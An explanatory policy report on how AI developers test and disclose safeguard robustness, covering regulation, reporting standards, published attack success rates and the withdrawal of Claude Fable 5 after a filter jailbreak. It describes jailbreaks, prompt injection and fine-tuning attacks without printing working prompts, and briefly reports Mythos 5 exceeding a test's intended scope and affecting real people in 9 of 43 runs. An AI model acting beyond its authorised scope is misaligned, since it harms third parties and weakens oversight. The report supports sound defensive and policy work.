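Readers can correct an attack success rate for the judge's errors only if the developer reports how often the judge was wrong. Laws in the EU and California already require the largest developers to report on severe risks, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws leave developers largely free to choose which attacks to try and which to describe, while voluntary guidance is more specific.

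### Binding duties in the EU

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", but the article does not list any attacks to test.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. For those that sign, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on testing, whose drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

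The chapter requires developers that sign it to assess how well their safeguards work, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The glossary defines whatever follows "including" as a minimum, so these developers must test their safeguards under attack. The two attacks named are only examples, and a developer can choose others. The breadth and depth of the testing must match how far the developer's safety argument depends on the safeguards. A developer that argues its model lacks a dangerous ability can therefore test its safeguards less than one that relies on them.

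The chapter is more specific about the testers than about the attacks. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They need suitable access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

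Developers that sign must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time they release the model. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim report. The full report has to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and how testers ran and scored the evaluations
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
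- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations.

The public gets much less information. Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

A developer could meet all these requirements without reporting a single prompt injection test. The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. An outsider stealing one person's messages through an email assistant doesn't clearly fall under any of the four. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and privacy is one of the examples they have to consider. But the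 chapter regulates models, and the danger to that person depends heavily on the tools and permissions of the finished product.

### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The payments news site The Paypers describes all three laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

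| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

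None of the duties in the table requires listing the attack classes tested. SB 53, as signed in September 2025, comes closest to requiring test results. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved, but the summaries don't have to name any attacks.

A safety framework sets out how a company plans to assess and manage severe risks. Twelve companies had already published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so the state laws partly make a voluntary practice mandatory. A framework can describe tests without committing the company to run them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's evidence that its checks would be sufficient at 50 per cent, partly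 because the framework listed only "potential" ways to test its safeguards.

The Illinois audits could let an outsider see details that the public can't. They will be less useful for judging attack coverage if auditors compare the tests only with the developer's own framework and that framework names no attack classes, because the auditors will then have no list of attacks to check the tests against.

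### Stating what the safeguards must achieve

The UK AI Security Institute has no power to make developers follow its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, which it published in February 2025. They set out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from gaining access at all, and others keep these protections effective over time.
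3. Gather evidence, for example from red teaming, fixed test sets or automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of it or review what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that worked at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so.

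The first step is harder than it looks because a usable requirement must specify a particular attacker and a threshold. The institute's example turns a rule against malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users" from carrying them out with the model. Read literally, a single successful jailbreak would breach that requirement, and Davies's team at the institute has broken every system it tested. Clymer and colleagues, who built their example safety case around the five steps, instead set a limit on the large-scale harm expected from the assistant. A developer can meet such a limit with imperfect safeguards if attacks are rare, slow or expensive enough.

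The institute said it expected to update the principles, but its web page still presents the original paper. It has published related work instead, including the example safety case in May 2025 and an article in September 2025 on how to disclose ways around safeguards.

A threshold is more convincing if the developer sets it before seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For full credit, a report must give the scores that would indicate the model has or lacks this ability, and state whether the evaluators chose those scores before or after running the test.

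### Describing how hard the testers tried

STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report earns full, half or no credit for each. The criteria cover details such as the number of test questions, the exact version of the model, the uncertainty of the results and whether anyone compared an automated judge with human graders. Only information in the report itself counts, even if a separate paper gives the missing details.

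McCaslin and colleagues designed this first version for fixed sets of questions and warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming. But one criterion concerns attacks and requires the report to state which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get past them. For full credit, the report must also describe how rigorous those attempts were, for example by giving the hours spent, or explain why there were none.

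The model answer for this criterion describes an imaginary red team that used 47 jailbreak techniques, 39 ways around content filters and 3 ways to recover knowledge the model had been trained to forget. The work took 240 person-hours over six weeks. This is more informative than "we red-teamed the model", but readers still can't tell which attacks the team tried. All 47 jailbreaks could be forms of role-play, or several could be the same attack under different names, as with GCG, for which Iyer and colleagues found 29 names.

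Red-teamers want similar information. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, which Ji and Shea-Blymyer of CSET presented at DEF CON 34, a large hacker conference, in 2026, reports on interviews with 17 practitioners. The practitioners agreed that a report should include the threat model, details of the method, the harms that testers produced, and information that helps fix the problem.

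The last item is missing from most other proposals. A developer can do little with a 5 per cent success rate, but can start fixing the problem if the report shows that the attacks got past the input filter. The third item's drawback is that it covers only harms that testers managed to produce, not failed attacks. Seventeen interviews are also too few to represent the whole field, and a customer or regulator may not need the same information as a red-teamer.

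Government evaluators have made similar recommendations for AI tests in general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends stating an evaluation's purpose and which uses it is meant to inform, and documenting its metrics, data and procedure.

### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* includes a small experiment that shows why FAR.AI wants developers to publish results both with and without safeguards. The researchers tested four models, now old, on weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

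| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The last column makes o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look similar, but o1 would probably give better answers to an attacker who got past the safeguards, or who stole the model and removed them. The middle column alone doesn't show the large difference between o1 and GPT-4o.

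FAR.AI couldn't get versions of the models without safeguards, so the chemistry scores are a substitute for a proper capability test. The compliance rates don't show how well refusals would withstand a determined attack, and FAR.AI recommends reporting that too.

Results without safeguards aren't always the worst case. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests. The training that stopped the version without safeguards from refusing may also have made it less capable. A developer that tested only that version could have underestimated what the released model could do.

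### Results for each product, and for harmless requests

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. One of its seven recommendations is to judge safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, meaning each combination of platform, access level and safeguards. A company may offer the same model through a heavily filtered chat app and, with fewer restrictions, to approved laboratories, so one set of results can't describe both.

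GovAI also wants developers to use shared benchmarks and break down the results by type of biological risk. Reports should state how easily someone can get past the safeguards and how the model performs once they have. Two benchmarks of refusals in biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) and *BioTIER* (2026), appeared in July 2026 alone. If developers choose different ones, readers won't be able to compare their scores.

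The proposal also requires false-positive rates, which show how often safeguards block harmless requests. Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every dangerous request, it will block about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. *BioSecBench-Refusal* tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The agents missed many concealed threats and also refused a significant share of routine research tasks.

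Refusal rates varied widely between companies. Some of that variation may be appropriate, because a consumer app open to anyone needs stricter safeguards than a service for verified scientists. GovAI recommends giving vetted researchers special access as models become more capable, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's own restrictions. A report that covered only the public app would omit the version with the weakest restrictions.

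GovAI wants requirements to become stricter as a model's ability to help with biological misuse grows, even if the model stays within the same broad capability tier. It also wants developers to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. The EU chapter requires developers to update their reports at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines the safety argument. Better evaluation methods can be enough to trigger an update, so a new kind of attack that defeats safeguards the developer had judged secure should trigger one too.

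GovAI also outlines composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from filters, access controls and monitoring after release. A single level would be easier for regulators to use, but it could hide a poorly defended attack route, as an average success rate can. Publishing the separate results alongside the level would avoid this.

### What a report would contain if it met every request

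The table combines the main reporting provisions, most of which are voluntary. STREAM's criteria apply to capability tests unless a developer chooses to use them more widely.

| Report item | Who requires or recommends it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | EU code, AI Security Institute, STREAM, red-teamers interviewed by Ji and Shea-Blymyer |
| Requirement or threshold that results must meet | EU code, AI Security Institute, STREAM |
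| Model version and active safeguards | EU code, STREAM |
| Test method | EU code, STREAM, red-teamers interviewed by Ji and Shea-Blymyer |
| Effort spent trying to get past safeguards | STREAM |
| Check on the accuracy of an automated judge | STREAM |
| Results with and without safeguards | EU code, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* |
| Samples of inputs and outputs | EU code (at least five per evaluation), STREAM (at least one) |
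| Harms found and information for fixing them | Red-teamers interviewed by Ji and Shea-Blymyer |
| Safeguard results for each deployment configuration | GovAI |
| How often safeguards block harmless requests | GovAI |
| Outside testing or review | EU code, AI Security Institute, Illinois (audits from 2028) |
| Reassessment after release | EU code, AI Security Institute, GovAI |
| Reason for each untested attack class | None of the above |

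A developer could provide everything in the first 13 rows and still not mention that nobody had tested instructions hidden in images. Two existing rules come close to preventing this. STREAM requires an explanation if testers never tried to get past the safeguards, but a single attempt of any kind removes this requirement. The EU code requires developers to record why they chose their methods, but the record concerns only the methods they used, and they don't have to show it unless the AI Office asks.

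FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a test for models to pass, so it doesn't oblige developers to explain gaps in their own testing.

A list of attacks written into law would soon be outdated. Lawmakers could instead require each developer to name a dated public list, such as the taxonomies from NIST or MLCommons, give the status of every class on it, and explain each class marked "not tested" or "not applicable". When the list changed, developers would have to update their reports, but lawmakers would not need to pass a new law.

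Developers might explain why they left an attack untested with stock phrases such as "outside the scope of this evaluation". McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar problem and replaced vague questions with specific ones. A standard for attack coverage could include questions such as which feature of the system makes an attack impossible, or when the developer plans to test for it.

### How much should developers disclose?

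Companies have strong commercial reasons to present their products as safe. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning against relying on safety claims that outsiders can't examine. But attackers can also read a detailed report. In their 2026 paper on the framing of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues note that some researchers publish their full prompts, while others, including Samvelyan and colleagues, withhold theirs to prevent misuse.

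Some details are much more useful to attackers than others. A working jailbreak is the most dangerous detail to publish, because someone with no skill can copy it. The names of attack classes reveal little, since NIST, MITRE and MLCommons already publish them. A success rate for each class could show attackers where to start, but they would still have to build a working attack. An entry marked "not tested" is less helpful to them than it might seem, because the safeguards against that class may be strong. Such an entry is riskiest when the class is easy to exploit and the product is already on the market.

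Publishing results by class and giving sensitive details to a government body or auditor would therefore meet most readers' needs. Under the EU code, the AI Office already receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while the public summary can omit anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. But the public summary doesn't have to include results for each class.

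Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Readers learn very little if the third party states only that it reviewed the confidential tests, so the statement is more useful if it also lists the attack classes those tests covered, which readers can compare with their own list.

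SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Without that description, readers can't tell whether a developer tested an attack class that is missing from the report or never considered it.

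Delaying publication can give a developer time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Under the EU code, a developer's disclosure rules can delay an outside evaluator's findings by at most 30 business days, unless, for example, publishing them would materially increase the risk. The delay helps when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can change the filters during that time. It protects open-weight models much less once people have downloaded them.

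For the email assistant, the public report could include the whole table of four attack classes, with the methods, budgets and results. The auditor would also get the emails and documents used in successful attacks and the details of any filters. If the developer had turned on image reading before testing it, the public version could temporarily replace the image row with a note that one class was withheld for security reasons. The auditor could then check that the row was restored once testing was complete.

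## What do published reports on current frontier models disclose?

Developers already publish many of the details that the reporting standards ask for. For example, Anthropic reports some prompt injection results for different numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards. Other published results are much less detailed. Some give only the change from an earlier model, or only a statement that testers found nothing severe.

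### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two November releases are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long review of their system card, follows the card's section numbers, which show how Anthropic arranges its tests. Biological threats come under the company's own risk policy. Cybersecurity, general safeguards and agent safety each have a chapter, and the agent safety chapter has separate parts on covert influence campaigns and prompt injection. Anyone who wants a list of the attack classes tested has to assemble it from at least four chapters.

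Customers also use this one model in several set-ups:

- In most of Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.
- Companies that connect to Fable through the developer interface have to configure this fallback themselves.
- Approved security and life sciences organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.
- Enterprise customers without that approval can still use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

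Monitoring varies too. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. For now, some eligible customers can use the model without any retention, so monitoring that relies on stored conversations wouldn't cover them. GovAI's proposal to report results for each deployment configuration would require separate results for these two set-ups.

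Anthropic's main public claim about the new safeguards is that they are as robust as those of Fable 5.1 but interfere less with use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing in Anthropic's apps produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology.

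The number of blocks can't show whether the safeguards are equally robust. If the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, new filters that block 55 per cent fewer would stop 450. Those could be all 50 dangerous requests and 400 harmless ones, or 20 dangerous requests and 430 harmless ones. Comparing the success rates of the same attacks on both versions would settle the question.

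Fewer blocks could also mean that Fable 5.1's prompt injection rates don't apply to Fable 5.2. When Gray Swan ran its stronger automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, the cyber filter sent most requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.2 handles more of those requests itself, the whole system may resist injections better even if neither model has improved.

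In the product page's capability scores, the column headed "Fable 5.2" gives 89.6 per cent for a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, but a label in the cell shows that the score belongs to Mythos 5.2. Fable blocks high-risk cyber tasks, such as writing exploits, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The score helps readers judge what an approved organisation, or someone who got past the filters, could do with the model, but not what an ordinary Fable user would get.

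Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, as an agent, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared, although it also helped most often with legitimate security work. In multi-turn conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance.

The card specifies that the agent tests ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. That detail can matter more than the choice of model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, the set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, gives results for older models attacked while using a web browser:

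| Model | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 4.6 in both columns. But if one report gave only Sonnet's rate without safeguards and another gave only Opus's rate with them, Opus would look seven times as secure. *Prompt Injection Robustness* also reports that Mythos Preview's 0.68 per cent is one success in only 148 attacks, so one fewer success would have made the rate zero.

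A model's standing instructions also affect the results. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, improved Mythos 5.1's responses. Its earlier card for Mythos 5 reports that changes to the same instructions largely dealt with weaknesses in areas including child safety while Anthropic worked on fixing them in training. A company that builds its own app on the model writes its own instructions, so its app may still have the original weaknesses.

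The summaries of the Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cards report no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. The meaning of that claim depends on the severity scale. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which SecurityBrief UK reports has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The score reflects how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, and two other measures. Because the claim covers only the critical level, readers also need to know how many less serious jailbreaks testers found and with what attack budget.

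### OpenAI, Google and open-weight models

OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results separately for direct attacks through chat and for instructions hidden in outside content. The hidden instructions worked about 75 times as often.

Gray Swan has published outside test results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and for Google's Gemini 4. These results measure the models' resistance to attacks, so they don't show how much OpenAI or Google discloses in its own card.

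Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier model than Gemini 4, is hard to use as evidence about attacks. Its development results cover automated safety evaluations and exclude human red teaming. The card reports these results as changes from an earlier model instead of rates, so an improvement of two percentage points could mean that unsafe answers fell from 40 to 38 per cent or from 3 to 1. Readers have to consult the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach and safety policies, and under STREAM's rules a report gets no credit for details that appear only in another document.

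In a post on indirect prompt injection, Google DeepMind (2025) said it built a system that continually attacks Gemini in realistic situations because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow and inefficient, especially as models change quickly. This is a good reason to automate frequent retesting, but it doesn't justify leaving people out. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human contestants beat challenges that automated search could not.

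OpenAI's August 2025 report on gpt-oss is still one of the most informative developer reports on an open-weight model. OpenAI simulated an attacker who could spend millions of dollars retraining the model, while the British and US governments tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 only as supplied.

### The independent reports

Gray Swan's tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. It covers nine risk areas, four of them catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company's researchers write the tests.

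The two benchmarks closest to the jailbreak tests in system cards measure how often attackers get help with chemical or biological weapons. They use single-turn and multi-turn attacks and report the chance of success in one attempt.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These results are much easier to compare than figures from different system cards because each column uses one benchmark. All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find universal biology jailbreaks by random search, because Gray Swan's benchmark doesn't require an attack to work on most requests.

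Gray Swan promises to publish every result, but the number of results varies by model. Astra has 16, Sol has 9 and Neon has 8, so a developer may be ranked on one benchmark but not on another.

The company's contest from 16 to 27 November was much larger than its 2025 competitions. It attracted 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, which gives an overall success rate of 2.8 per cent. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a typical participant could do.

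Gray Swan hides the models' names from contestants. This makes the comparison fairer, because contestants can't concentrate on a famous model or use what they already know about it. A real attacker usually knows which product they are attacking and can prepare for it, so the contest may understate how often real attacks would succeed.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it rates, since it tests models for AI developers. It publishes an independence policy alongside the results. The tracker includes injection results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to be scoring a system it helped make. The scores may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them while the test items remain private.

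Artificial Analysis takes a narrower approach in the index it launched on 1 December. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. It covers offensive cyber requests, self-harm, child safety and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). Malicious tool calls, disclosure of personal or training data and model theft are left for future versions.

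The firm chose to begin with harms that almost everyone condemns and that serve no legitimate purpose. This avoids arguments about what a model should refuse, but it also leaves out some of the hardest cases for a safeguard, such as questions about a software flaw from someone who may want to repair it or exploit it. Because the adversarial test is only one of five parts of the overall score, a model's score could rise while its resistance to attack fell.

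Industry partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft, AI21 and Naver, helped identify the harms of most concern. All four develop models, so companies with an interest in the results influenced what the index measures.

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, which often has closer access because it works with developers before and after release. Its published jailbreak results, from Davies's talk, give the hours experts needed to break each system. They cover users seeking harmful help, not outsiders trying to take over an agent.

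Readers also need to check which kind of test the institute ran. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an evaluation in which the institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. These runs are important evidence about the model's behaviour, but they can't count as successful jailbreaks because no one had to get past a safeguard.

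These independent reports are also connected through Gray Swan, which supported the risk taxonomy that accompanied the Artificial Analysis index. The taxonomy's five areas closely match the five "general risks" in Gray Swan's own tracker. Gray Swan also supplied the injection benchmark and the automated attacker that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1. If its researchers have overlooked a class of attack, several reports could have the same gap.

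### The reports compared

"Not examined" in this table leaves a detail open and doesn't mean that the tester failed to report it.

| Report | Attack classes | Method, testers and effort | Deployed safeguards | Result | Reason for the method or stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | Biological and cyber misuse, influence campaigns, prompt injection | Not examined | Differ by product | Safeguards "as robust" as Fable 5.1's, with 55% fewer blocks | Not examined |
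| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | For injection, Gray Swan's fixed attacks (15 tries) and its automated attacker (200 tries per computer-use scenario) | Filters on; injection detectors both on and off in one coding test | Fixed attacks: 1.0% within 15 tries. Automated attacker: 9.26% of coding tries | Filters passed some requests to an older model |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Jailbreaks, malicious use of agents, prompt injection | Includes tests in Claude Code and computer use; effort not examined | Off for agent tests | Refused malicious agent requests least often; no critical-severity jailbreak found | Wider safety margin while Anthropic reduces false alarms |
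| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct and indirect attacks | Not examined | Not examined | 0.05% direct, 3.77% indirect | Not examined |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful fine-tuning | OpenAI's researchers, with up to millions of dollars of computing assumed | Refusals trained away | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold | Attackers can retrain open weights; small training sets |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Content safety | Automated tests | Not examined | Changes from an earlier model | Listed results exclude human red teaming |
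| UK and US institutes, Kimi K3 | Offensive cyber requests | Government testers, 32-step simulated attack | As supplied by Moonshot | Average of 17 steps completed | Model not modified |
| Gray Swan, tracker | Chemical and biological jailbreaks, among others | Private test items, one attempt | Not examined | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% and 2.9% | Private items stay out of training data |
| Gray Swan, November contest | Attacks devised by the public | 4,508 people, 5.7 million messages | Not examined | 2.8% of messages | Contests supply adaptive attacks |
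| Artificial Analysis, index | Plain harmful requests and common jailbreak techniques | Five evaluations; number of tries not examined | Developers' services for closed models; no filters for open weights | Combined score for refusing harm and answering harmless requests | Starts with harms that have no legitimate use |
| UK AI Security Institute, Davies's talk | Jailbreaks | Institute's experts | Not examined | From 10 minutes to over 7 hours; every system broken | Time is a rough measure |

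### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Gray Swan's contest page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest model to break, with an attack success rate of 0.3 per cent per attempt. The company's chemical weapons benchmark gives GPT-6.2 Astra a success rate of 1.4 per cent for one attempt. A customer comparing these figures from different tests could easily conclude that the older Terra is almost five times as resistant as Astra.

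The two tests count attempts differently. In the contest, an attempt is a single user message. The benchmark includes attacks that take several turns, and apparently counts each whole attack as one attempt. If contestants averaged five messages per attack, Terra's 0.3 per cent per message would be about 1.5 per cent per attack, slightly worse than Astra's rate.

That conversion still wouldn't produce a fair ranking. The benchmark covers only requests for help with chemical weapons, and the contest's goals may have been easier or harder to achieve. Contestants also used some of their messages to explore and learn, which lowers the success rate even if they eventually find a reliable attack. Comparing Terra with Astra requires results for both models from the same contest or benchmark.

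The gap can be even wider between developers. In an automated test that SC Media reported at Fable 5's launch, the attacker had up to 400 turns and could backtrack whenever a safeguard blocked it. The result is not meaningfully comparable to a rate measured on single messages.

### Where reporting is strongest and weakest

Prompt injection has the most complete reporting, mainly because of Anthropic. Its system cards separate coding from computer use, give results for repeated tries and compare several models on the same attacks. They also include embarrassing results, such as the 31 of 40 coding scenarios that Gray Swan's attacker broke at least once. The main weakness is that so many of the attacks come from Gray Swan. Customers should want a second source, because PromptArmor's office tasks produced a much higher attack success rate for Opus 5 than Gray Swan's benchmark did.

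Outside reports, taken together, give the best evidence on jailbreaks in weapons and cyber domains. FAR.AI measures the cost of finding reusable static attacks, Gray Swan measures success within one attempt, and the UK institute measures expert time. Each method can expose weaknesses that another would miss. Developers' headline severity claims are less useful because readers can't convert them into a success rate or a cost.

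Reporting on misuse over several turns is weaker. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card usefully lists the topics where the model got worse, but not by how much. "Regressed in influence operations" could mean a difference of one percentage point or twenty, and a customer running a social media service would need to know which.

The gap between the threat and the evidence is largest for tampering with open weights. Anyone can attempt it once a model is released, yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier developer, OpenAI, that had reported testing for it before release.

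Service disruption and poisoned training data are the least visible classes. Neither is named in Gray Swan's nine risk areas or the five areas of the Artificial Analysis taxonomy, though individual tests might fall under a broad heading such as "security". Both schemes have a heading for data protection, but Artificial Analysis has postponed testing it.

### Why developers hold details back

Publishing details of an attack can help attackers, and preparing those details takes time. Both are better reasons for developers to leave them out than keeping a report short. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but a document of that size can still be brief about a particular attack.

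Anthropic gave both reasons when it defended a related decision, launching Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against some uses of the model for developing other AI models. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with few false alarms.

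Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and to give developers a reason for each refusal. The security argument was weak, since under Kerckhoffs' principle defenders should assume that attackers know how a safeguard works.

Anthropic has since shown that a developer can describe its safeguards in more detail without publishing a working attack. When it restored access to Fable 5, it listed the kinds of cyber harm that the model's filters are and are not designed to prevent. Readers can use such a list to tell whether a successful attack is a failure of the safeguards or falls outside their purpose.

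Time pressure is a more understandable reason, since a developer may finish testing only days before a launch. But customers start using a model as soon as it is released. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and promoted it as its most capable model before publishing a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. A short report on launch day that marked the missing tests and gave a date for the full version would have answered much of that criticism without delaying the release.

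Some critics want clearer reasons more than additional data. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The same question applies to attack results, because a reader who learns that 2 per cent of attacks succeeded still doesn't know whether the developer would have delayed the model at 5 per cent.

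Outsiders have begun to review developers' reports as well as their models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent the cards are and whether readers can verify their claims. Such reviews give developers a reason to improve their reporting even when the law doesn't require it.

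Anthropic could also reuse the format of the misalignment part of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which sets out a threat model and numbered claims, then has sections on limitations and on considerations outside its scope. Adding those two sections to each chapter on attacks would take a few pages and give readers a place to look for attacks that nobody tried.

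## What did the recall of Claude Fable 5 reveal about adversarial testing?

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards and reported no universal jailbreak, a claim that the dispute did not disprove.

### From launch to recall

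Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, as do the later 5.2 versions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests were routed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

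Anthropic said at launch that an outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red teams had found none either, according to the company's statement in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic didn't say whether anyone had found a partial jailbreak.

Within days, Amazon researchers got past the filters with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the matter with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

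On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

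The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, an automated filter trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

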